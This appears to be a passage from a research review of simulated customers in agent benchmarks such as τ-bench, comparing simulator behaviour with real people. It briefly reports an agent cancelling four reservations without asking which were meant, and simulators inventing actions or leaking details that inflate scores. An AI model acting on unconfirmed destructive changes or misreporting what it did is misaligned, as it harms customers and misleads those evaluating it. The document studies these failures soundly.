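τ-bench customers can only talk. In the telecom tasks that Barres and colleagues added in τ²-bench, the simulator also has tools, which operate a simulated phone. In one task, a customer called John Smith has had no service for a few hours. The software has switched on airplane mode and dislodged his SIM card. The agent can look up his account but can't touch his phone, so it has to tell him what to check. He calls a tool that shows the phone's status and reports that airplane mode is on. He switches it off at the agent's request, still has no signal, and finally reseats the card, which fixes the problem.

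The simulator uses tools to check what the phone shows, so it doesn't have to make this up. Grading is also more flexible, because the program checks whether the phone has service at the end and accepts any way of getting there. The researchers generated 2,285 such tasks by combining simple faults and used 114 of them.

GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. Barres and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty came from working through a customer, by giving the agent control of the phone and replacing the conversation with a written summary of the problem. Success rates were 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Part of this gain may come from the summary, because the agent learns from it at the start what would count as a fix.

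Barres and colleagues also had two annotators review each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulator, such as contradicting its instructions or misusing a tool.

| Tasks | Conversations reviewed | Simulator errors | Errors that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with the original τ-bench study, in which Yao and colleagues attributed only 2 to 4% of the failed airline conversations they sampled to the simulator. The newer rates are percentages of all conversations, not just failed ones. GPT-4.1 failed 44% of airline tasks, so if 13% of all conversations contained a fatal simulator error, the simulator would account for roughly 30% of the failures. The two studies used different models and annotators, but a gap this large suggests that the early estimate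 was too low, at least for later versions of the test.

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the phone's tools. This is plausible for errors overall, though telecom customers also have simpler goals. The evidence is weak for fatal errors, because they occurred in only six retail conversations and three telecom conversations.

### Faulty tasks and corrections

Some of the expected answers were wrong too. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), working for Amazon, checked every airline and retail task. One expected answer exchanged a product for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbid. Others had the wrong passenger or gift card. The researchers estimated that, because of such faults, even a perfect agent could score only about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the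 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when she had two on file and the grader accepted only one.

They corrected the tasks and released them as τ-bench Verified. The next table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
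| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. A company that chose its agent by the original scores could have picked the wrong one.

The *Benchmark* page on Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for agents lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known faults. Princeton HAL reports a best accuracy of 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known faults.

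Correcting the answers does not help if the rules are unclear. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) looked for places where the written policy supports more than one course of action. For instance, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers with any ticket upgrade to a better cabin. The policy does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents offer this and others refuse, but the grader accepts only one answer.

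Cao found 15 such gaps in the airline's rules, which affected seven of the 50 tasks. Three models, each with four attempts per task, succeeded 37% of the time on those seven tasks and 51% on the rest. Their results also varied more between attempts at the same task, with an average variance of 0.110 compared with 0.068. Unclear rules can therefore make an agent look unreliable when it is only choosing between two defensible readings. An impossible task makes an agent look more reliable, because failing every attempt counts as being consistent.

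The retail rules had two gaps, but neither affected any scores. The shop's software updates an order's status after the first return or exchange and then rejects further changes, so an agent cannot act on the ambiguous reading. The airline's software leaves more of the rules for the agent to enforce. Cao suggests that gaps matter when rules are too complex to build into the tools, but acknowledges that comparing two domains cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of enforcement.

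The two audits disagree about one of the airline's rules. The policy lets an agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight after "changing or cancelling the reservation". In some expected answers, the agent gave the certificate to customers who did neither. Cuadron and colleagues treated this as a mistake and removed the certificate. Cao argues that the wording could describe the usual order of events rather than set a condition, which would make the original answer defensible. When careful readers disagree about a rule, an agent's score on the task is weak evidence of its competence.

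In March 2026, Sierra released a revised version of τ-bench, which it maintains. *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) credits many of the fixes to outside audits, especially Amazon's, and to contributors including Anthropic. According to Cao, the revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the ambiguous rules as they were. In two tasks that depend on the upgrade question, Sierra rewrote the customers' instructions so that the workaround is right in one and wrong in the other. Cao recommends adding a sentence to the policy instead, since that would also settle the question for future tasks.

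### Scores after the corrections

Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, though part of the rise in scores comes from corrections to the tasks. Sierra reports that text agents that reason before answering score about 85%. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies on deployed language models, the best models routinely scored above 80% on the airline and retail tasks in May 2026.

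τ³-bench also has harder tasks, set in a bank. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks at the release, and 40% when Sierra handed it exactly the documents it needed. Searching was therefore only part of the problem. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. If every task had the same 37.4% success rate, the chance of four successes in a row would be only about 2%. So GPT-5.5 must have completed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time.

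Sierra also introduced simulated callers who speak with accents, interrupt, and lose patience with silence. The best voice agents completed 31 to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26 to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. Agents often fail because they mishear a letter in a name or email address and then can't identify the caller. *τ-Voice*, the paper on these tests, attributes 79 to 90% of the failures to the agents, which leaves 10 to 21% for the simulated callers and the rest of the setup.

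### Ways to build a simulated user

The simplest simulator is a general-purpose language model with a written role, as in the Mei Davis task. The role takes only a few sentences to write, and editing it is enough to change the customer. But models play the same role very differently. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) told several models to play an "extremely distraught" customer. GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset, while Llama 3 added stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears.

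Zhu and colleagues then removed the instructions about mood and manner from τ-bench's tasks and kept the facts. The same agent's success rate on the retail tasks rose with all six simulator models they tried, on average from 61% to 68%. It barely changed on the airline tasks. Some of the difficulty of the original retail tasks therefore came from simulated customers exaggerating the mood and manner they were given.

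A second approach adds rules about when the simulator may disclose facts. In τ²-bench, each task separates what the customer knows from what they don't. One airline customer wants the same flight she took on May 10th but doesn't know its number, so the agent has to look it up. General rules require the simulator to give information only when asked, treat anything missing from its instructions as unknown, and carry out one requested action at a time. Without such rules, a simulator can give away the whole task in its first message, and the test no longer shows whether the agent asks the right questions. The rules help only if the model follows them, and it often doesn't, as shown by the error rates Barres and colleagues found for simulated airline and retail customers.

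Developers can also take the customer's goal from a real session. Zhu and colleagues did this with WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-4o read the first ten messages of a conversation and wrote down what the person wanted. A second copy then pursued that goal in a new conversation, and a third compared the result with the original. The simulated user matched the real person's level of knowledge in 93% of cases, but matched their tone, writing style, way of giving information and pace of conversation in only 6 to 8%. For example, one person had asked a question in lower case with no punctuation, but the simulated user opened with "Hi there!" and wrote in full sentences.

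RealUserSim gives simulated users the manner of real people. Zhu and colleagues used more than 14,000 WildChat conversations to build 7,275 profiles, one for each user. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, most with examples from the person's own messages. One command is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and it is followed by sentences in which the person did so. The examples show the model how strongly to follow each command, since a command alone tends to produce a caricature. When testing a profile against a conversation, the researchers removed any examples taken from that conversation.

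With profiles, the overall match rate rose from 24% to 45%. The knowledge category, which already had a high match rate, accounts for about two-fifths of that 45%. The average for the other four categories rose from about 7% to 33%, so the imitation still failed two times out of three. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the users and judged the matches, and it may miss differences that a person would notice.

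Zhu and colleagues gave these profiles to τ-bench's customers and found that agents scored an average of 3.2 percentage points lower on airline tasks and 3.5 lower on retail tasks. The changes ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 15.5, both with the same simulator model but on different sets of tasks. Reassigning the profiles at random moved a model's score by 6 to 8 points on average, so the overall effect could be mostly noise.

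The individual failures are more informative because they show whether the agent or the simulator was at fault. One customer with a terse profile told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", without saying which two she meant, and the agent cancelled four instead of asking, as a reliable agent would have. In another task, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant, agreeable profile, the simulator accepted the cancellation the first time the agent offered it. The simulator broke its instructions, so counting the result as the agent's failure is misleading. Giving a simulator more realistic manners can make it worse at following its instructions.

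All of these methods use a model trained as an assistant, which learns to reply to a user's messages. The alternative is to train a model to write the user's messages. Naous, Laban and colleagues did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), training UserLM on WildChat conversations to produce the user's messages and decide when to stop. Such a model learns habits that nobody thought to write into a prompt. However, these habits come from people talking to chatbots, and they may not suit a customer complaining to an airline. RealUserSim has the same limitation, and Zhu and colleagues note that WildChat's users are mostly young and well educated.

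### Why a better assistant can make a worse customer

Customers often leave things out, write carelessly, and answer a different question from the one the agent asked. Developers train assistants to be complete, clear and helpful, so an assistant playing a customer tends to write a tidy message that contains everything the agent needs. This tendency may be stronger in assistants whose training worked better.

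A helpful simulated customer can raise an agent's score by doing some of the agent's job. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Sonnet, playing the customer, tended to volunteer information despite instructions to withhold it. They also tested an ideal customer who was clear, decisive and cooperative. With GPT-5-mini as the simulator, the agent completed 71% of retail tasks for this customer, compared with 51% when the simulator had no particular manner.

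A stronger model should be better at parts of the simulated user's role, such as remembering a long instruction, keeping track of what it has already disclosed and operating a phone. These skills improve functional fidelity, meaning how well the simulator follows its instructions, but they don't make it hesitate, misunderstand or lose interest as a person would. Naous and colleagues found that better assistants made worse simulators. Zhu and colleagues cite a comparison with real people, by Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, in which more capable models were no more faithful.

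### Comparisons under fixed conditions

A benchmark of this kind is best at comparing two agents, or two versions of one agent, on identical tasks. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard on τ-bench Verified. Before any action that would change the database, a second model described the action in plain language and asked the simulated customer to confirm it. Such actions made up 14 to 18% of all steps, so most steps needed no confirmation. With Qwen3-Thinking as the agent, these confirmations, along with a routine that trimmed old text from the conversation, raised success from 58% to 69% on airline tasks and from 67% to 81% on retail tasks. Reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each change worked about as well. On airline tasks, success reached 79% with both methods.

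Stronger agents gained less from the full set of safeguards. GPT-5 improved by 3 points on airline tasks and 2 on retail, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 8 on airline and lost 1 on retail. The gains from confirmation are probably near the upper end of what real customers could provide, because the simulated customer has the right goal in its instructions and never gets tired of questions.

Cuadron and colleagues chose to confirm only database changes because these seemed to decide whether a task succeeded. Each extra or missing change was associated with a drop of 55 to 96% in the odds of success, compared with at most 19% for an extra or missing lookup. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, because the grader compares databases. An unnecessary change therefore nearly always means failure, while an unnecessary lookup doesn't alter the database. This makes the analysis weak evidence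 for being more careful with changes than with lookups, though there are good reasons to be.

Researchers comparing agents have to hold the simulator fixed, among other conditions. Zhu and colleagues ran the same GPT-4.1 agent on the original retail tasks with six different simulators, and its success rate ranged from 49% with GPT-5-mini to 75% with GPT-5. This range is wider than the one between the agents in Amazon's comparison. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the customer, Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Cuadron and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, so scores from these studies are not directly comparable.

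The simulator's settings also affect results, especially for reliability. Yao and colleagues ran the simulator at a temperature of 1, which makes a model vary its wording between attempts. Barres and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which makes a model produce nearly the same wording each time and may raise an agent's pass^k.

Even with a fixed simulator, the design assumes a user who knows what she wants before the conversation starts, is satisfied by only one outcome, changes her mind only if the script calls for it, and stays until her business is finished. Repeating a task therefore cannot test how an agent handles customers who misremember their booking, decide halfway through that they want something else, or give up after a few questions.

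## Experiments that run the same tasks with real people and with simulators

Researchers can directly measure how much a simulated customer distorts a test by replacing the simulator with a person and keeping the tasks, agent and scoring the same. Xuhui Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using all 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant read a customer's instruction, played that customer in a chat with the agent, and typed a stop command once the business seemed finished. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout the study.

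The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Since 77.8% is the highest of many results, the typical overestimate is smaller. The agent completed less than 63.6% with four models trained to imitate people, including UserLM. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

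The researchers used a language model to filter the human sample, keeping only conversations in which the participant seemed to play the role properly and answer the survey carefully. One researcher judged 51 conversations by hand and found 40 acceptable, but the model had rejected six of those 40. Filtering may also remove some participants who behave like the careless customers a real airline serves, which would make the human sample look more like the simulators than real customers do.

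### Terse people and obliging simulators

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues compared four kinds of behaviour: style, the amount and timing of information, questions and expressions of doubt, and reactions when something goes wrong. A program searched the customers' messages for listed words and patterns. For example, it counted "please" and "sorry" as polite and "on second thought" as a change of approach. The table compares people with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the customer's role.

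| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change the approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, the order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account and asked again, and the participant tried a user ID. Later the agent asked which order the participant meant, and the answer was "I am not sure". GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The simulator took three turns and the participant took eight. Both had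 supplied the same details at first, so the failed lookup may have been due to chance rather than the terse wording.

Simulators also tend to disclose more at the start. On a subset of 50 tasks, people put 32% of their words into their first two messages, while GPT-5-mini put 43% there.

The contrast in an airline task, where the agent brought up the wrong reservation, matters more for oversight. The human participant answered "No" to the proposed changes and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent explained that the reservation was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, while the customer wanted to change one from New York to Chicago. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one, but still told the agent to add three bags to the Seattle booking. The airline requires agents to get a yes before changing anything, but this rule doesn't prevent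 unwanted changes if the customer agrees to them.

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate patterns, so the examples don't show how common such exchanges are. A higher count also can't show how customers respond to errors, because the program looks for angry words and changes of approach in all of a customer's messages, not just the messages that follow an agent's mistake.

### Whether the customer thought it worked

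After each conversation, participants answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and what it was like to deal with. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had scored as failures to be successes. They judged 33% of the scored successes to be failures or only partial successes. So participants were about equally likely to call a conversation successful whether the program had failed it (70.6%) or passed it (about 67%).

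The participants were not necessarily right. A customer may be pleased with an agent that broke the airline's rules in her favour, and she does not check the database against an answer key. But Cuadron and colleagues showed that the answer key for this version of τ-bench contained many mistakes, so some of the scored failures were probably good service. The program also counts a correct refusal as a success, though the customer may be unhappy with it. It recorded a success in 81% of the conversations where participants reported that a policy had blocked their request. An airline would want both the program's scores and the customers' judgments, because they measure different things.

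A language model can't easily replace customers in rating the agent. When GPT-5.1 answered the same survey, it rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's range. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for task completion.

### Errors that cancel out

An agent can have the same average success rate with simulators as with people even when simulators give the wrong success rate for every kind of task. For example, if half the tasks are hard and half are moderate, an overestimate on one half can cancel out an equal underestimate on the other.

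| Tasks | Success with simulators | Success with people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 40% | −20 points |
| Moderate | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A company that used the simulated results to decide which requests to send to human staff would send them too many hard ones and trust the agent too much with the moderate ones, even though the simulator looks perfect on average.

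Outcome calibration is how closely an agent's success rates with simulated users match its rates with real people. To measure it without letting errors cancel, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted tasks into groups by difficulty and averaged the size of the error in each:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} w_b\,\left|\,s_b^{\text{people}} - s_b^{\text{sim}}\right|$$

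Here *s*<sub>b</sub> is the agent's success rate on tasks in group *b*, and *w*<sub>b</sub> is that group's share of the conversations. In the example, the error is ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 points. Errors can still cancel inside a group, so the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the tasks.

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues used the same measure with five groups of participants. Their median simulator had a calibration error of 12.3 points, but even comparing one group of participants with another gave an error of 8.1 points, because each task had only one conversation per group. Much of a typical simulator's error would therefore remain if another group of people replaced it. On this evidence, simulators differ from people more in how they talk than in how often the agent succeeds with them.

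### The User-Sim Index and an attempt to raise it

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues combined their results into one score out of 100, the User-Sim Index. It is the plain average of six parts: the four kinds of behaviour, outcome calibration (100 minus the error in points), and agreement with people's survey answers. For behaviour, they compared the simulator's figure on each measure, *M*, with the figure for people, *H*:

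$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

The score is 100 if the simulator's average equals the real customers' average. GPT-4o scores 48 on politeness, because 49.0% of its messages are polite against 15.3% of real customers' messages, and 7 on very short messages (1.0% against 29.0%). The formula compares averages over all customers, so a simulator could score well without reproducing any individual customer's behavior.

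The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. The largest shortfall was in style, where no simulator scored above 61 and people scored 87. Stronger models were reliably better only among OpenAI's models. An overall score can also hide information a developer needs. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, as low as the figure for people, but an index of only 60.3.

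To make the simulator behave more like a person, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional ones became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The test used one prompt and one model, so it shows only that fixing the simulator is not simple.

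Giving simulators profiles of real people doesn't reliably bring results closer to those with human users either. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, the agent's overall success rate differed by 21 points from its rate with people. Profiles from RealUserSim, a collection that Zhu and colleagues built from chatbot conversations, increased the difference to more than 30 points. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, which learns a compact description of each user from recorded conversations, reduced it to 12. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, the difference was 9 points without either method, and neither consistently reduced it.

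### Retail customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether simulators represent some people better than others. They used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant played the customer in four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that people would write as they normally do.

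Like Zhu and colleagues, they first varied only the simulator, using all the retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a narrower spread than Zhu and colleagues found.

For the comparison with people, they grouped tasks by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a GPT-4o customer, and took three tasks from each group, from zero successes to five. The agent's simulated success rate on these tasks was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, only about 5 points lower, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

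Part of this pattern would appear by chance. A task that fails all five runs, or succeeds in all five, would often have mixed results over more runs. If tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, those with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of about 14%, and even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of nearly 9 points on this test. The levels do seem unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks changed level when the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran it again. Chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall on the moderate tasks, where the same assumption gives an average true rate of about 57%, though that result is based on only three tasks.

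This study and the larger one agree more than their headline findings suggest. In both, the agent did better on average with typical simulators than with people. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues emphasise that average, while Seshadri and colleagues show that it can hide the opposite result on the hardest tasks, where the agent does worse with simulators than with people. This may be because a simulator tends to handle a task the same way each time and so keeps failing at the same point, while people try different things and some succeed. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so there is no reason to expect their percentages to match.

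Dialect made a large difference. The next table gives results for the American participants, who described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants in the United States | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

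The gap in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. All the groups worked from the same 18 tasks, so the unstable difficulty levels can't explain the gap. But race and dialect went together in this sample, and the study cannot separate the effect of how people worded their messages from that of other differences between the groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

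Of the simulator's messages, 39.2% were polite, compared with about 20% of people's. Telling the simulator to use fewer polite expressions reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city worsened the match with Kenyans by 8.6 points. A single default customer cannot match all of these groups, and adding a nationality to the prompt does not reliably correct the mismatch.

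The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones, because people misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might overlook its inability to recover from a customer's confusion. Some of that confusion probably comes from the experiment, though, since a participant is more likely to overlook a line in a script than a real customer is to forget why they contacted the shop.

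### Several assistants, and other kinds of task

Neither study had people use more than one agent, so neither can show whether simulators would rank two agents in the same order as people would. Benchmarks are mainly used for such rankings. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) covered nine models, but these were chat assistants without an airline's or shop's tools to operate. In 909 conversations, 107 people got help with a maths problem or a piece of writing and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Simulators worked through the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

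The researchers grouped the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 groups for each kind of task. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 1 if both put the groups in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With a simple prompt that told the simulator to reason before writing, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Profiles that described how a particular person wrote and behaved raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. The tutoring result is close to the practical limit, because even GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations had a correlation of only 0.83 with people's ratings.

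Profiles also shortened the simulated students' messages from an average of 90 words to 24, closer to the 16 that people averaged. A tutoring conversation cost 9 cents with a simulator and $5.33 with a person.

These are the most encouraging results for simulators, but GPT-4o wrote each profile from a recording of the person the simulator then played. Developers testing a new service have no such recordings. On the writing tasks, people rated all the assistants similarly except two small models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, so much of the agreement there could come from recognising two weak assistants. Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5, but had no human ratings for most of them.

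The results are less favourable in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, some with a language model's help and some with any other source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using other sources, and simulated patients did not predict this failure.

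People who oversee agents must decide when to believe them, and researchers have tried to simulate that decision too. In *Rel-A.I.*, Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed people only the start of an AI system's answer and asked whether they would use the answer or look it up themselves. People's choices depended heavily on how certain the opening sounded. For college mathematics, 90.1% relied on the answer when the wording was confident and 14.6% when it was doubtful.

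Wang and Hu (October 2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave language models the same 90 questions that an earlier study had given people. The earlier study published 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty. Among the larger models, Mistral Small came closest to those rates, with an average error of 22.5 percentage points. One very small model looked up every answer, while another usually relied on the answer, even one that began doubtfully.

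The models were more useful for ranking the 15 conditions, mostly because confident wording made both the models and people more likely to rely on an answer. They were poor at predicting how reliance varied by subject. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no differences would have given an average error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu calculated that a repeat of the study with new people would differ from the first by about 3.5. Giving the models varied personalities again had mixed effects. For one model, it reduced the error on the overall rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased the error on the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

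This replication is a weak test of current simulators. Wang and Hu tested no model larger than 72 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial models. They also had to guess which question went with which wording, and the human figures come from 50 people whose individual choices are not public. Still, the experiment gives no support to a developer who wants to use a model to predict when people will trust an agent.

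### Customers who are free to leave

Participants in the τ-bench studies had no real flight or money at stake. Like simulators, they pursued goals the researchers gave them. Comparing the two can reveal differences in manners, but it reveals little about customers who lose interest. The studies also cover only airline and retail service, mostly in short conversations, and Xuhui Zhou and colleagues caution against extending their results to coding or research.

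*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones. A Chinese matchmaking service had recorded 2,790 conversations between its AI sales agent and parents looking for a partner for their child, and 793 of these ended in a verified payment. At up to three points in each conversation, Chen gave a simulator the preceding messages and the parent's background, and had it write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

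The simulator's messages were about right for parents who eventually paid, but showed too much interest for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for the simulator, and weighed up the purchase in 21.9%, compared with 40.1% for the simulator. The simulator seldom agreed to buy when the real customer hadn't, and mostly erred by portraying customers who were leaving as still considering the purchase. An agent tested on such customers gets little practice at recognising a refusal, and the test may make pressure look more effective than it is.

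Chen then added an instruction that the simulator could be uninterested or impatient. Its average excess of interest shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size, but the difference between its errors on non-buyers and on buyers barely changed, because it became too reluctant when playing people who later paid. Chen's conclusion that prompting cannot solve the problem is too strong, because the simulator had no information about who would buy. Even a perfect simulator, replying as customers in that position typically do, would seem too keen compared with those who later left and too reluctant compared with those who later paid. The average excess is better evidence of a fault, and the new instruction removed most of that excess.

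## Tests of the simulators and of the measures used to judge them

Researchers can measure how well a simulated customer follows its instructions (its functional fidelity) without recruiting real customers. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) did this for seven language models. Each model played the customer in 375 τ-bench tasks set in telecom, airlines, retail and banking, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout.

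Claude Opus 4.8 turned each customer's instructions into four to eight criteria, such as not giving a phone number until the agent asks for it. A different model checked the criteria, and Opus then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had taken part. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulator met every criterion:

$$\text{User Fidelity Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} c_{ij}$$

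Here *c*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the simulator met criterion *j* in conversation *i* and 0 if it did not, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is the number of criteria in that conversation. The standard is strict enough that, with the average of 5.7 criteria per conversation, a simulator that met each one 97% of the time would score only about 84%.

| Simulator | Agent's success rate | Fidelity, all domains | Fidelity, telecom |
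|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | 32.5% |

The agent's success rate does not reliably show which simulators followed their instructions. With Qwen3.6-35B as the simulator, the success rate was 77.9%, close to the highest, but the simulator broke its instructions in nearly four conversations out of ten. Across all seven simulators, the simulator broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations.

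### Breaches that the score misses

The most common fault was giving information too early. In one telecom task, Qwen3.6-35B opened the conversation with the customer's name and phone number, so the agent didn't have to ask who was calling. The agent still passed. Early disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average, and in many comparisons the rate rose. But in successful conversations, the agent asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call when the customer disclosed too much.

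Simulators also invented facts. Gemma 4 26B told the agent it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool to do so, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. That conversation also counted as a success.

When a simulator stops early, abandons the goal or accepts a forbidden outcome, it usually affects the score. The agent's success rate was 52 points lower on average in these cases, and a developer who looks only at the score will blame the agent. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that 137 of 500 workflows failed with a standard simulator. The agent was hardly at fault, since it chose the right tool in 99.98% of the cases checked. The simulator had skipped steps, done them out of order or ended the conversation too soon. A redesigned simulator reduced the failures to 34.

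All seven of Jain and Sandhu's simulators did worst on telecom tasks, where Barres and colleagues' annotators had found the fewest errors. The two studies may have counted different things. A simulated phone helps keep a customer from misreporting the signal, but it doesn't stop the customer from volunteering a phone number.

The fidelity scores are probably a little too high, because the judge missed some faults. Simulators skipped a required action in 54 of 658 telecom conversations, according to the software, which records every tool they use, but Opus passed 23 of these conversations on every criterion. Jain and Sandhu also ran each task only once per simulator, so the two-point difference between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B may be due to chance.

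Making a simulator follow its instructions better can lower the agent's score. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated customer a stack of things still to say, as Schatzmann and colleagues did in 2007. A language model updates the stack, then writes the customer's next message. On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, this improved the simulator's behaviour with all six models tested, as judged by another model. The agent's success rate rose with all six on retail tasks but fell with four of them on airline tasks. Zheng and colleagues point out that leaked or invented details can give the agent shortcuts, so the task may become harder when the simulator stops providing them.

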